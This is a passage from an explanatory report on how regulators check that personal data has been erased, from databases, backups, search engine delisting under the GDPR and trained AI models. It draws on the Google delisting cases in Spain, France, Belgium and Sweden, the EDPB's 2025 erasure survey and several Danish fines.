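# Auditing the Erasure of Personal Data from Trained AI Models: What Data Protection Enforcement Teaches

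## What does a duty to erase require, and what changes when the data has trained a model?

The right to erasure lets a person require an organisation to delete the personal data it holds about them. Personal data is any information that relates to an identifiable person, so it includes an order history or a forum post as well as a name and address. In the European Union, the right comes from Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which also calls it the "right to be forgotten". Public regulators called data protection authorities enforce it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings those authorities together, keeps a register of their final decisions in cross-border cases. The EDPB's *2025 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2026) reports that more than 500 of those decisions concern erasure, more than any other topic.

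Checking an erasure has mostly meant looking where the record used to be, which works for a customer file but not for a trained AI model. Training uses a person's data to help adjust a very large set of numbers, and leaves no record of the person in the model that anyone could look up. An auditor must therefore use the model's behaviour or the developer's paperwork to infer whether the data has gone.

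### What Article 17 requires

The duty falls on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. Under the official text on EUR-Lex, the controller must erase a person's data if any one of six grounds applies:

- the controller no longer needs the data for the purpose for which it collected or used it;
- the person withdraws the consent on which the use rested, and no other legal ground supports it;
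- the person objects, and the controller has no overriding legitimate grounds (an objection to direct marketing succeeds without any weighing);
- the controller has used the data unlawfully;
- EU or national law requires the erasure;
- an online service collected the data from a child on the basis of consent.

For text scraped from the public web, the relevant ground for erasure is often the person's objection. The developer never asked for consent, so it typically relies on its own "legitimate interests". Once the person objects, the developer has to demonstrate compelling grounds that override the person's interests.

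Even where a ground for erasure applies, the controller may keep the data it needs for freedom of expression and information, a legal obligation or public task, public health, legal claims, or archiving, research and statistics that erasure would make impossible or seriously impair. Each exception covers only the data needed for its purpose, so a shop that must keep an invoice for the tax office cannot use that obligation to keep the customer's browsing history.

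The regulation requires erasure "without undue delay" but sets no fixed period for it. The "one month" that people usually quote is the Article 12 deadline for the controller to tell the person what it has done, or why it refuses and where to complain. The controller may take two further months for complex or numerous requests if it explains the delay within the first month. This distinction hardly matters for a database, where deletion takes seconds, but it could matter a good deal for a model that a developer retrains once a year.

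Article 19 also requires the controller to tell every recipient of the data about the erasure, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort, and to name those recipients if the person asks. If the controller made the data public, Article 17 adds a looser duty to take reasonable steps, given the available technology and the cost, to inform other controllers that the person wants links and copies erased too.

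The burden of proof lies with the controller. Articles 5 and 24 require it to "be able to demonstrate" compliance, so an authority does not have to find leftover data before it can ask questions. Neither article specifies what counts as a demonstration. The EDPB recommends that controllers verify each erasure and be able to show it. The good practices it lists include software that automatically records deletions. Such a log is good evidence that a command ran on one system, but it does not show whether copies remain elsewhere.

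The GDPR may change. In October 2026, EU member states agreed on a negotiating position on a package of amendments, and that position keeps the current definition of personal data, as White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

California has a comparable right to delete. Businesses have 45 days to respond, extendable to 90, and can leave data in backups until someone restores the backup or next uses it commercially, according to the state's privacy agency (CPPA, 2026). So far, the right has covered only data that the business collected from the person. A bill, SB 923, extends it to data about the person from other sources (CalPrivacy, *California Expands Privacy Protections by Strengthening Deletion Rights*, 2026), a change that takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Sourcepoint, *California's 2027 privacy bills explained*).

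### Deleting, delisting and removing influence

People use "removal" for three acts that have little in common technically. Deleting a stored record means taking the data out of a file, table or disk so that nobody can read it there again. Delisting means that a search engine stops showing a link in the results for a person's name, while the page stays online and other search words still find it. Removing data's influence from a model means changing the model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on the data. Researchers call this unlearning and define it in several competing ways.

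An organisation can do any one of these without the others, so a truthful answer can mislead. A developer that deletes a training file can truthfully write "we have deleted your data" while the model trained on that file stays in use, unchanged. Blocking a name in a chatbot's answers achieves none of the three. In *Models in the dark*, a survey of erasure across the chain of firms that build and supply AI models, Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026) point out that such filters leave the data in the model and that users have found ways around them.

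### One customer's data

Hanneke Vos, an invented person, bought a back brace from an online shop. She also posted a question under her full name on the shop's public forum, asking whether she could use a rowing machine with a slipped disc. A few years later, she wants all of this data erased.

Hanneke's order is in the shop's **customer database**. Erasure here means that no record about her remains in the main table, the newsletter list, the support mailbox or any other copy the shop made, except the invoice that tax law protects. The shop's staff can check by searching for her name or customer number, and an authority can ask to watch them do it. Hanneke can request access to her data, but if the shop replies that it has none, she has to take its word. Closing her account would not be enough. The EDPB describes controllers that let people delete an account or app but kept the data internally,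 believing they had complied. Replacing her name with a code would not be enough either, because the shop could still link the code to her.

The shop also makes a **backup** every night. Editing one customer out of a backup can damage the copy that the shop would need after a ransomware attack, and the EDPB accepts that changing backups is not always advisable. In that case the shop must keep track of erasure requests and apply them again to any system it restores. So "gone" can mean that a newer backup has overwritten the old one, or only that Hanneke's data cannot come back into use. Only the shop can test this directly, but an authority can ask for the overwriting schedule and the list of requests, or have the shop restore a backup and check it. The shop therefore has to keep a record of who asked for erasure, which the CPPA expressly allows for this purpose.

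Her forum post has also entered a **search index**, the table in which a search engine pairs words with the pages that contain them. After the search engine delists the post, a search for "Hanneke Vos" no longer returns it, though a search for "slipped disc rowing machine" still does. Anyone with a browser can check this, while the other places in this story are harder for outsiders to check. To have the post itself deleted, she has to ask the shop.

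Before the shop took the page down, an AI developer had copied it into a **training set**, a collection of text that may run to billions of documents. The post is gone from the training set when none of the files contain it or the copies that other websites made of it. Searching so much text takes effort and can miss a misspelt name or a version that the developer's software reformatted, but a search for a given string of words still either finds it or doesn't. Only the developer or an authority with access to the files can run the search, and Hanneke has probably never heard of the developer.

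### What training does to her post

A language model takes in text and calculates a probability for every word, or fragment of a word, that might come next. The result depends on the model's **parameters**, of which a large model has billions. They start out as random numbers, and training adjusts them. Software feeds in a stretch of text, compares the model's probabilities with the word that actually came next, and shifts the parameters very slightly in the direction that would have made that word more likely. In symbols, each step replaces θ with θ + η∇log p(θ), where θ stands for all the parameters together, p(θ) is the probability that the model gave to the right word, ∇log p(θ) is the direction in which the logarithm of that probability rises fastest, and η is a small step size. The software repeats this across the whole training set, usually averaging over many texts at each step, which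 mixes the effect of Hanneke's text with the effects of other people's before the parameters change.

Suppose her post begins "Hanneke Vos, Deventer". Before the training step on it, the model might have given "Deventer" a one in 50,000 chance of following her name, and afterwards one in 40,000 (the figures are made up). That difference comes from tiny changes to a vast number of parameters, and later steps on other texts change the same parameters again, so when training ends, no separate part of the model holds her post.

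Often the trace is too faint for the model to reproduce anything. Sometimes it is strong enough, especially if the text appeared many times, and this is called memorisation. Grasshoff and colleagues recount that researchers have extracted personal data from models word for word or nearly so. They also stress that a model is not equivalent to its training data. It may fail to retain an item because its capacity is limited or because of the random order in which training presented the texts. Finding Hanneke's post in the training set therefore does not establish that the model can reproduce it, and deleting the post from the training set does not change an existing model.

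A query can search a database's name column and return the matching rows or none. A model's parameters can't be searched this way because they are numbers, such as 0.0127, and none of them stands for Hanneke or anybody else. To find out what the model will produce about her, someone has to prompt it and read the output. Even if a hundred prompts produce nothing about her, another one might. Output that does mention her is not conclusive either, because models also invent details and infer them from other text.

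On the strictest reading, Hanneke's post is gone only if training without it could have produced the model's parameters. Retraining from scratch without the post achieves this. Grasshoff and colleagues say that most experts regard retraining as the closest match to the GDPR's requirements, but that it is very expensive. The developer is best placed to check whether any other method has worked, because it has the training files and can read the model's exact probabilities. An authority with the same access could do the same. Hanneke, who has only a chat window, might easily conclude wrongly that the model holds nothing about her.

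The developer might also reply that it cannot find her in the parameters. Article 11 of the GDPR excuses a controller from erasure if it demonstrates that it cannot identify the person, unless that person supplies information that makes identification possible. Grasshoff and colleagues find the argument reasonable given today's technology, but warn that reading Article 11 broadly would create a dangerous loophole. Whether parameters legally contain personal data is a separate dispute.

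The shop now runs a support chatbot on a model that it licenses from the developer. The model is connected to a **retrieval index**, which stores passages from the forum and help pages, each with a list of numbers that encodes its subject. When a customer asks a question, software fetches the passages closest in subject and adds them to the model's input. The index is an ordinary store of records, so the shop can check whether Hanneke's passage and its numbers have been removed. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether an answer about her came from the index or from the model's parameters, but the shop can test this by switching the index off and asking again. Without that test, it may delete the passage, see the answer disappear, and close the request even though the model can still produce the text in response to a different prompt.

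Retraining by the developer also doesn't change the shop's copy. Firms license or download models, train them further on their own data and pass them on. Grasshoff and colleagues call these descendants "models in the dark" and observe that firms in the chain typically know only the firms directly before and after them. Under the duty to tell recipients, the developer can pass Hanneke's request to its direct customers, but it may not know whom to tell beyond them.

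### A yes-or-no answer and a probability

Data protection law assumes that data is either deleted or not, and Grasshoff and colleagues identify this as one of the assumptions that trained models undermine. The assumption suits the shop's database, where a query shows whether Hanneke's row is there. A query covers only the tables somebody thought to search, so a shop that forgot its support mailbox will wrongly conclude that her data is gone, but it can correct this by searching more places. By contrast, no list of prompts can establish that a model no longer holds her data.

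A test of the model instead produces a score, such as the probability the model assigns to the exact wording of Hanneke's post. Suppose her post scores higher than 97 out of 100 comparable posts that the model was certainly never trained on. That is some evidence that her post left a trace. But three in a hundred unseen posts score as high by chance, so testing a thousand people whose data was never used would produce about thirty false alarms. An unremarkable score would not prove that the developer complied, because a trace could be too weak for this test to detect and still show up in another. An authority ruling on compliance would therefore have to decide how many false alarms and misses to tolerate, a decision it doesn't face when checking whether a row has been deleted from a table.

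## How did regulators check that search engines had delisted results?

Hanneke Vos could check the search index more easily than any other place that held her data. Regulators who enforce delisting can check it the same way, by searching for the person's name and looking for the link.

The duty to delist comes from a 2014 judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, in *Google Spain SL v Agencia Espanola de Proteccion de Datos*. Mario Costeja González, a Spanish lawyer, had complained that a search for his name led to a 1998 newspaper notice about the forced sale of his property over social security debts, which he had long since paid. According to EU Law Radar's *Case C-131/12, Google Spain*, he had first asked the newspaper to take the notice down, without success. The Court held that Google was responsible for its search results even though other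 people had published the pages. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's summary, a person's privacy rights override, as a rule, both the search engine's economic interest and the public's interest in finding the page by searching for that name, but the public's interest can prevail if the person has a role in public life.

The judgment covers only searches on a person's name. This narrow scope has helped enforcement, because it amounts to a description of the test.

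### Running the check

The checker searches for the person's name and looks for the exact web address in the results. If the address appears, the removal has failed, and a dated screenshot is good evidence of that.

If the address doesn't come up, the checker can't be sure that the search engine delisted it. The link may be far down the list, or the site's owner may have deleted the page or told search engines to ignore it. Bertram, Bursztein and colleagues (2019), in *Five Years of the Right to be Forgotten*, describe a popular Italian news site that had blocked search engines from roughly 20% of the pages that people had asked Google to delist. Google had refused to delist some of the pages the site blocked. A checker who found one of those links missing could wrongly credit Google with removing it.

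Two more searches help show whether a link has been delisted. A search for the page's title alone should still find it, because delisting only affects searches that include the name. A search for the name and title together should not find a delisted link, but should bring up one that is merely ranked low. Xue, Magno and colleagues (2016), in *The Right to be Forgotten in the Media*, tried the combined search on google.com, where Google was not yet delisting, for 80 people whose links it had removed from its European sites. For 26 of them, the link was not among the first 200 results for the name. When the researchers added the article's title, it was always in the first ten.

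The checker then has to repeat the search on other versions of Google and from other places. Google removes delisted links from all its European versions, and from every version for people searching from the requester's own country. A link delisted for someone in Sweden can therefore be missing from google.com in Stockholm but visible on google.com in New York, as Google intended.

Delisting orders tend to refer only to searches on the person's name, so somebody has to decide whether that includes a maiden name, a nickname or a common misspelling. A checker who tries only the official spelling may approve a removal when people can still find the page by searching for another version of the name.

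Each check also holds only for the day someone ran it, because Google sometimes restores links, occasionally for good reason. Bertram and colleagues describe a businessman, convicted of benefit fraud, who got 150 links delisted by submitting forged proof of his acquittal. Reviewers restored all of them after they discovered the forgery.

### What Google's own figures show

By 16 February 2025, when the published series ends, Google had received 1,728,375 requests covering 6,809,234 web addresses, according to its *Requests to delist content under European privacy law*. It had delisted 3,028,798 addresses and declined to delist 2,876,931, a removal rate of 51.3%. Google excludes from that rate about 900,000 addresses in requests that await review or need more information. With those included, it had delisted about 44% of the addresses.

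The rate has risen over time. It was roughly 43% in August 2017, according to *Privacy, freedom of expression, and the right to be forgotten in Europe* (2025). Reviewers may have become more generous, or people may have learned which requests succeed, but we can't tell which from the totals alone.

Bertram and colleagues, all of them Google staff, give a fuller breakdown for the first five years. In that time, 502,648 requesters asked Google to delist 3,231,694 addresses, and Google delisted 44.5% of those addresses. It delisted 96.8% of pages showing personal information such as a home address, but 19.5% of those about professional wrongdoing and 3.4% of those about someone's politics. A group of 1,000 heavy users, many of them law firms and reputation managers, made up 0.2% of requesters but submitted 16% of the addresses. The median decision time fell from 85 days in the first two months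 to six days after January 2017.

All of these numbers come from the company that the authorities are supposed to be checking. Bertram and colleagues acknowledge that they could not publish the addresses or the reasons for each decision without exposing the people who had asked for privacy, so nobody outside Google can redo the analysis. Outsiders would also have had no obvious way to spot a calculation error that Google found in its totals in December 2019. Google's *Search removals under European privacy law visible changes* records that the correction reduced the totals by 65,063 addresses and 4,056 requests.

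The figures also count an address as "delisted" when Google decides to remove it. Someone still has to search to check whether the link has stopped appearing.

### France and the question of where

Google was openly delisting links only on its European sites, so the French data protection authority, the CNIL, did not have to uncover a hidden breach. A user in Paris could see a delisted link again by switching from google.fr to google.com. For more than half of the 80 people they studied, Xue and colleagues found the delisted article within the first 20 google.com results for the person's name.

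In 2015 the CNIL told Google to delist worldwide. Google refused, and in March 2016 the CNIL fined it €100,000. Around the same time, Google began using searchers' locations to hide delisted links on google.com from people in the requester's country. The CNIL did not think that was enough, and the French courts sent the dispute to the CJEU.

In *Google v CNIL*, decided in September 2019, the CJEU held that EU law does not require worldwide delisting. A search engine must delist on its versions for all member states and, where necessary, take measures that prevent users in the EU from reaching the link through other versions, or at least seriously discourage them. The Court left national authorities free to order worldwide delisting after weighing privacy against freedom of information. In March 2020 France's highest administrative court annulled the CNIL's decision.

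Swedish courts had reached a similar result. Nexus Decode's *Swedish court holds that Google can be only ordered to undertake limited* (2018) reports that the Swedish authority had ordered Google to delist results worldwide for one man, and that a Stockholm court limited the order in May 2018. The authority's attempts to appeal did not overturn the limit.

Under these rulings, a checker has to search from inside the EU, because a link that appears in a search from New York proves little about compliance with EU law. The check should also include the search engine's non-European versions. A determined user can still get round the block with a proxy, a service that makes a search seem to come from another country. The phrase "seriously discourage" presumably allows for some of that, but it sets no numerical threshold for a checker to test.

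### Belgium: a refusal and the wrong defendant

The Belgian case began when a man with a role in public life complained that Google had refused to delist several results about him, including articles on a harassment complaint that had been dismissed years earlier. In July 2020 the Belgian authority fined Google's local subsidiary €600,000. It accepted that results linking the man to a political party could stay, but found that Google should have delisted the articles about the harassment complaint.

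Everyone agreed that the links appeared in the search results. They disputed whether Google had to remove them, and then whom the authority could punish. In June 2021 the Market Court in Brussels annulled the fine because the authority had not properly justified holding the Belgian subsidiary responsible for a search engine run by Google LLC in the United States.

### Sweden: two links that stayed up

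The Swedish case is the clearest example of a check, because the authority, then called Datainspektionen, set out each step in *Tillsyn enligt EU:s dataskyddsförordning 2016/679* (2020). Its audit of Google, opened in 2015, included 13 complaints from people whose delisting requests Google had refused. In May 2017 the authority ordered Google to delist results in five of those cases by 2 August.

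Members of the public later told the authority that Google had not fully complied. On 8 June 2018, staff ran the searches and found that links from two of the five cases still appeared.

One link led to a forum thread containing a profile of a man, including his ethnicity, religion, mental health, sexual preferences, family and address. Google replied that it had dealt with this case in May 2017, but it had delisted only the thread's first page. During the original audit, the authority's staff had seen a link to the second page, whose address was identical except for the characters "p2" at the end. Google argued that only the man could ask it to delist that page, and that he had to specify the exact address. But he had written in his original request that the whole thread violated his privacy. He filed a new request on 12 October 2018, and Google removed the link the same day.

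Datainspektionen found that both the request and its own order had covered page two. It added that Google could easily have discovered this by looking at the search results when it carried out the order. Google had apparently not run the simple check described above, or had run it too narrowly.

The other link led to a newspaper article about crimes that a person had allegedly committed. Google had challenged the order in court and lost, and it removed the link on 11 June 2018, three days after the authority's search. The two sides disagreed about when the judgment had taken effect, and therefore whether Google was late. The same article later appeared at a new address on the newspaper's site and came up again in searches for the person's name. Because Google said the new address had not existed when the person made the request, Datainspektionen accepted that its order did not cover the copy,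 and the complainant had to notice it and ask again.

Both cases show a weakness in checking by address, which gives a clear result but only for the exact address checked. A checker who had searched only for the thread's first page would have recorded a success while the second page, with much the same content, remained visible.

The audit also covered Google's routine practice of telling site owners which addresses it had delisted, which searching for names would not have revealed. Datainspektionen had criticised this practice in 2017, and Google's request form mentioned it. The authority objected that an owner could work out who had requested the delisting. If a page names several people, the owner can search for each name and see which search no longer returns the link. The owner can then republish the page at a new address, which defeats the delisting. Google had delisted 5,690 addresses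 after requests from Sweden between May 2018 and February 2019, so the practice potentially affected thousands of people.

In March 2020 Datainspektionen fined Google SEK 75 million, about €7 million. Of this, SEK 25 million was for the two links and SEK 50 million for the notices and the misleading text in the form. The legal maximum, based on the worldwide turnover of Google's parent company, was about SEK 51.2 billion.

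A Stockholm court cut the part of the fine that rested on the searches from SEK 25 million to SEK 2 million in November 2020, partly because it found that Google had removed one of the links without undue delay, according to Edvardsen's *Swedish court rejects Google's appeal in RTBF case*. But it agreed with the authority that Google could not use the design of its form to limit what people may ask for. A second appeal court reduced the total again in 2021 and ordered Google to pay SEK 50 million for the notices, as Lexology's *Swedish court upholds Google fine* reports. In December 2022 Sweden's highest administrative court declined to hear the case, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Rejected Supreme Administrative Court appeal in IMY case against Google*.

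Nobody seriously disputed what the staff saw on their screens on 8 June 2018. The arguments were about what the request covered and when the deadline fell, and more searches would not have settled either question. Google still notifies site owners in some cases, but says in its *European privacy requests Search removals FAQs* that it no longer shares any personal data about the requester.

### Spain: requests passed to a public archive

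The Spanish authority, the AEPD, also penalised Google for how it handled removal requests, fining it €10 million in May 2022. Google had been sending the requests to the Lumen Project, an American archive that collects and publishes demands to take down online content. The information sent could include the person's identity, email address and reasons for asking, as well as the address of the page. The AEPD found that Google had no legal basis for sending this information and that doing so undermined the purpose of asking for erasure. It also criticised Google's forms for giving people no choice about the transfer.

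The case began with complaints from individuals. A Google search for their names could have shown nothing they objected to, even though the archive held a record of what they wanted people to forget.

### Working out who asked

Xue and colleagues used news articles to show that a delisted link can reveal who requested the delisting, even without a leak. Several British media outlets had responded to Google's notices by republishing lists of the affected pages, and the researchers collected 283 links, 167 of them from the BBC. Google had not told the outlets who made the requests.

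The researchers used the method that Datainspektionen later warned about. They extracted the names from each article with software, about two on average, and searched the British version of Google for each name together with the article's title. They concluded that a person had made the request only if the article was missing from the results for that person's name. This identified 80 requesters, who accounted for 103 of the 283 links. As a control, the researchers ran the same searches on google.com, and every missing link appeared there.

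The method found nobody for the other 180 links, most likely because the articles did not name the requester. For example, a victim's relative might want an article delisted even though it never mentions them.

The researchers then tried to find delisted articles that nobody had republished. They collected 85,123 addresses from the site of the Spanish newspaper *El Mundo* by searching for terms related to crime and investigations, then narrowed these to 4,164 articles and 6,410 combinations of article and name. They searched for every combination on google.es and found two articles that Google had apparently delisted, along with the people who had probably requested it. Xue and colleagues estimated that someone with enough computers to get round Google's limits on automated searching could uncover 30–40% of delisted media links across the EU. They described this as a conjecture, and it relies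 heavily on the British sample, in which they identified requesters for 36% of the links.

When the outlets republished the links, the people who had requested delisting did not usually get more attention. Xue and colleagues counted tweets mentioning the requesters in the two months before and after republication. Of the 44 people with usable data, 20 were mentioned more often afterwards and 24 less often. However, the outlets had published only the links, and Xue and colleagues thought that publishing the names as well might have had a much larger effect.

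The leak is hard to fix because a snooper can detect delisting the same way an auditor does, by comparing a search that includes the name with one that does not. Google could hide the article from every search, but that would go well beyond what the CJEU required, and Xue and colleagues noted that many people would regard it as censorship. It might not work anyway, since someone who already had the article could notice that no search found it.

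### What a name search cannot show

Delisting is easy to check because Google's results are public, the order names an exact web address, and anyone can repeat the search. In Sweden, ordinary people with no inspection powers found a failure that Google had missed or ignored. An authority could test an output filter, the chatbot counterpart of delisting, in much the same way. When data must be removed from a model's parameters, however, the authority has no address to look for.

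A checker who still finds a link in the search results cannot tell whether the request was justifiably refused, wrongly refused or lost. Google sends the requester a brief explanation and publishes anonymised examples that it selects itself. Bertram and colleagues report that 25.8% of requests filed after reviewers began labelling them in 2016 failed because of the requester's own errors, such as an incomplete address. Datainspektionen had told Google that it must investigate unclear requests before giving up on them, but only Google's files could show whether it did so in those cases.

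To judge a refusal, someone has to read the page and weigh the person's privacy against the public interest. Datainspektionen did this for its 13 complaints and ordered Google to act on five. We can infer little from this about the nearly 2.9 million addresses that Google has declined to delist, because people who complain to an authority are not a random sample. Some authorities have been reluctant to judge even the complaints they receive. The Dutch authority mediated in some disputes with Google and told the remaining complainants to go to court, according to *Freedom of expression and 'right to be forgotten' cases in the Netherlands* (2025).

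The check also doesn't cover the source page. Costeja González won his case, but the newspaper did not have to remove the notice. An authority has to inspect a publisher's own systems to find out whether the publisher has erased the data.

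## What did regulators find when they inspected ordinary deletion?

Anyone can check a delisting with a browser, but checking that a shop has deleted a customer's record requires looking inside the shop's systems. In 2025, 32 data protection authorities examined how organisations across Europe handle erasure, and they mostly relied on what the organisations told them. The authorities learned a good deal about procedures, but much less about whether anyone's data had been deleted. Some older Danish cases better show what an authority can learn by examining the systems themselves.

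### The 2025 questionnaire

The EDPB regularly picks a topic for national authorities to investigate at the same time. It chose erasure for 2025 because people often use this right and often complain about it. The authorities agreed on a questionnaire and had it translated into 20 languages. Each authority decided whom to send it to. The results appear in the EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), which the board adopted on 10 February.

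The authorities contacted 7,943 controllers, and 764 answered. Of these, 431 were public bodies, 325 were private and eight fitted neither category. Each authority collected between 3 and 155 answers. The EDPB's *National Reports on the CEF Right to erasure* (2026) shows how much the samples differed. Denmark asked six online casinos, Estonia asked 12 retailers with loyalty schemes, and Czechia asked 20 companies, most of them online shops. Bulgaria contacted thousands of organisations and received 23 answers.

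For 23 of the authorities, this was a fact-finding exercise to learn how controllers work rather than to establish a breach. The other nine opened formal investigations or continued existing ones, and every controller they contacted replied. But some of these formal investigations involved less than the term suggests. Denmark's investigation used the same questionnaire, with an added question about whether the casinos knew of the authority's web page on erasure. Cyprus is counted among the nine, although it surveyed nobody for the action and instead reported what it had seen in investigations over the years.

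The questions covered internal procedures, staff training, reasons for refusing requests, communication with the people who made them, and technical methods of deletion. Some authorities also asked for supporting documents and compared them with the answers, while others relied on the answers alone.

### What the authorities reported

Almost two thirds of the authorities rated compliance as "average", and a few rated it "high". Luxembourg's authority, the CNPD, adds in *The right to erasure in practice* (2026) that compliance varied very strongly with an organisation's size, its sector and the number of requests it received. Large organisations tended to have better procedures, and authorities that compared private companies with public bodies found the companies better organised.

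The most common problem, reported by 17 authorities, was that controllers had no procedure for erasure requests, or had one that was incomplete or out of date. Thirteen authorities said some controllers gave people too little information about the right to erasure. More than a dozen reported problems with the exceptions to that right, which some controllers applied without looking at the individual case. Half of the authorities raised concerns about backups.

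Many controllers said they had no procedure because they received few or no requests. Most of those that answered had received no erasure requests in the previous two years, and about 70% received fewer than ten a year. That is a reasonable excuse for a small firm, but it means that whoever handles the first request has to work out the law alone. At some of the German controllers, the only instruction was to forward the request to the head of the company or the data protection officer.

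Controllers also struggled to say how long they needed to keep data. One couldn't work out separate periods for its different activities, so it applied the longest period to all of them. If a controller doesn't know when it stops needing a record, it can't easily judge an erasure request that claims the data is no longer necessary.

### Failures that would carry over to models

According to the seven German authorities that took part, controllers often had difficulty identifying every place where they stored a person's data, which they must do before they can delete all of it. This was particularly difficult when the data was spread over paper files, several databases and outside contractors. The EDPB mentions one controller that assumed personal data in emails was out of scope.

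Suppose the shop overlooks Hanneke's messages in its support mailbox and then exports the mailbox to train a chatbot. Most methods of removing data's influence from a model start from a list of the texts to remove, which nobody has made in this case.

Backups caused a similar problem. Many controllers excluded them from erasure by default and gave no reason. Others waited for a newer backup to overwrite the old one, so the delay depended on a schedule unrelated to the request. The German authorities found controllers that never removed personal data from backups and had no process to stop deleted records from returning when they restored one. Some did not know they needed a record of past deletions to prevent this.

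A few controllers had found ways around the problem, such as overwriting a person's details in the backup with random characters so that the file keeps its structure. The EDPB says it may issue guidance on what "without undue delay" means for backups. For now, an authority that finds a deleted customer's data in a six-month-old backup has no agreed time limit to enforce.

AI developers also keep backups. They save copies of a model's parameters during training, known as checkpoints, and keep older releases in case a new one goes wrong. Any copy saved after the model trained on Hanneke's post may carry a trace of it. If the developer removes the trace from the current model but later goes back to one of these copies, the trace returns. Waiting for the old copies to expire may not help, because developers often build a new version by continuing to train the parameters of the previous one.

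Chatbot providers could repeat the mistake of treating a closed account as erased data. A provider might let users delete past conversations from the screen and count that as erasure, even though it had already trained a model on those conversations.

The last of these failures is weak anonymisation. The GDPR does not apply to data that no longer relates to an identifiable person, so a controller may anonymise a record instead of deleting it, provided the anonymisation works. Many controllers do this because they want to keep the statistics, or because removing a row would break other parts of an old system. Several authorities found that the result was often not anonymous. Some controllers had only masked part of the data or replaced the name with a code. Some large organisations used weaker methods than some mid-sized ones.

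The Czech retailers mostly anonymised by hashing. A hash function turns an input, such as a phone number, into a string of characters that looks random, and nobody can run the calculation backwards. But the same input always gives the same string. Danish phone numbers have eight digits, so there are at most 100 million of them, and an ordinary computer can hash them all within minutes. The result is a table showing which number produced which string. Adding a secret key to the calculation stops outsiders from doing this, but not the controller that holds the key.

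Developers sometimes make a similar argument about models, that training has turned personal data into anonymous parameters. Regulators and courts disagree about when that is true. Many controllers were wrong about whether their ordinary database tables were anonymous, even though they could open and read them, which is a reason to ask developers for evidence.

### How far to trust the answers

Nobody appears to have checked the answers against the systems they described. The national reports from Bulgaria, Cyprus, Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, the German authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, describe no inspection of a controller's systems carried out for this action. The German authorities list on-site visits, but as part of their earlier work. None of these reports mentions a question about AI training, and the subject isn't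 among the seven recurring issues the EDPB identified. We therefore can't tell from the action how many of these organisations had trained a model on customers' data, or what they did when one of those customers asked for erasure.

Another weakness is that fewer than 10% of the organisations contacted replied. Four of the authorities that contacted the most controllers heard from between 0.6% and 14% of them, while the other fact-finding authorities heard from at least 60%. The EDPB lists possible reasons for not replying, including a lack of staff, outdated addresses, the summer holidays, fear of an investigation and the absence of any procedure for handling requests. The last two suggest that the organisations that did not reply were, on average, worse at erasure than those that did. A few authorities, including those of Finland and Latvia, also let controllers answer anonymously, which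 may have encouraged honesty but made it hard to follow up on a bad answer.

Some of the answers contradicted each other. Most of the Estonian retailers said they had rejected no erasure requests in three years, yet elsewhere they described several reasons for keeping data, such as accounting law and unpaid purchases at self-service tills. Some said they used no outside firms to handle customers' data, but their other answers showed that they did. In Czechia, most companies said they deleted data from backups, but some added that this happened only when a new backup overwrote the old one. The Czech authority wrote that it had "certain doubts about the consistency of the answers". It could spot these problems because the questions overlapped, but it had no way to detect a wrong answer that was consistent with the others.

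The technical answers are even weaker evidence because many controllers had received no erasure requests. A controller that has never erased anyone's data on request can only describe what it would do. In Bulgaria, 14 of the 23 respondents had received no requests in three years, and almost 43% of respondents skipped the questions about how they handle particular situations.

I would not read much into the word "average" either.

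Each authority used the form to grade its "general impression" on a scale from very high to very low, with no criteria for the grades. Bulgaria chose "high" but noted that many respondents lacked an adequate procedure. The EDPS also chose "high". It had asked the EU institutions only for figures, such as how many requests they had received and rejected, and based its view of their compliance on its other supervisory work.

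The answers are still useful, because a controller has little reason to invent a failure. One that tells its regulator it never deletes anything from backups is probably telling the truth. A claim to delete everything securely deserves less trust, particularly when the controller supports it only by referring to its cloud provider's processes, as happened in Estonia. The failures that the EDPB lists are therefore probably real, and probably more common than the answers suggest.

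### What the Danish authority examined

Denmark's data protection authority reports a company to the police and proposes a fine. A court then decides whether to impose it, so the authority's evidence has to persuade the court.

The Danish data protection authority's first proposed fine under the GDPR was against the taxi company Taxa 4x35, as the law firm NJORD Law's *Første bødeoplæg fra Datatilsynet* explains. The company said it anonymised its trip records after two years. In fact, it deleted the customer's name but kept the phone number for another three years, because the number was the key to its database. The authority found almost nine million trips that the company could still trace to customers, and proposed a fine of DKK 1.2 million.

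Taxa could have written in good faith on a questionnaire that it anonymised customers' data after two years. The problem becomes obvious only when someone checks which fields remain in the record.

In the clearest example, the authority inspected the furniture chain IDdesign in 2018 and looked at how its customer systems handled old data. IDdesign had redesigned an older system, but three of its stores were still running the previous version, and NJORD Law reports that the company had done nothing to make sure anyone deleted the old data by hand. According to Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR fines, IDdesign had kept the data of about 385,000 customers for longer than necessary. It had also set no documented deadlines for deletion in its new customer system.

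An inspector who tested only the redesigned version might have been satisfied, so the authority had to find out which version each store was using. An auditor of an AI developer would similarly have to find out which versions of a model are still in use.

The authority proposed a fine in June 2019. The High Court of Western Denmark eventually fined the company, by then called ILVA, DKK 1.5 million, according to GRIP's *Danish furniture chain fined DKr 1.5m for GDPR failures*.

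The authority based its case against Danske Bank on missing documentation, not leftover data. For more than 400 systems, which held data on millions of people, the bank could not document whether it had rules for deleting and storing personal data or whether anyone had deleted data manually. PogoWasRight's *Danish SA fine proposed for Danske Bank* reports that the authority proposed a fine of DKK 10 million for breaching the duty to be able to demonstrate compliance.

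This approach suits large organisations, because no inspector could search 400 systems by hand. It might also suit models, because nobody can search their parameters either. But it proves less than a search would. The authority established that the bank could not show it had deleted data on time, but did not establish how much old data the bank held.

All three cases concerned the general duty to delete data after a set time, which is easier to check than individual deletion requests because the inspector doesn't need any names. If the company's own rule sets a limit of two years, the inspector can sort the table by date and look at the oldest rows, or count every record past the deadline with a single query.

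To check individual requests, the inspector needs a list of the people who asked for deletion and must search for them in each system. A sample is usually enough. Suppose an inspector picks 60 granted requests at random and finds no leftover data for any of them. If the shop had mishandled one request in 20, the chance of this result would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. The inspector can therefore be fairly confident that the failure rate is below one in 20, though only in the systems searched.

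Deletion logs make this work faster. Some German controllers give each request its own ticket, and the EDPS suggests a central register that records, among other things, whether the data was deleted across all systems. The register is itself a self-report, but an inspector can check it by searching the systems for people it lists as erased.

### Complaints that end with a letter

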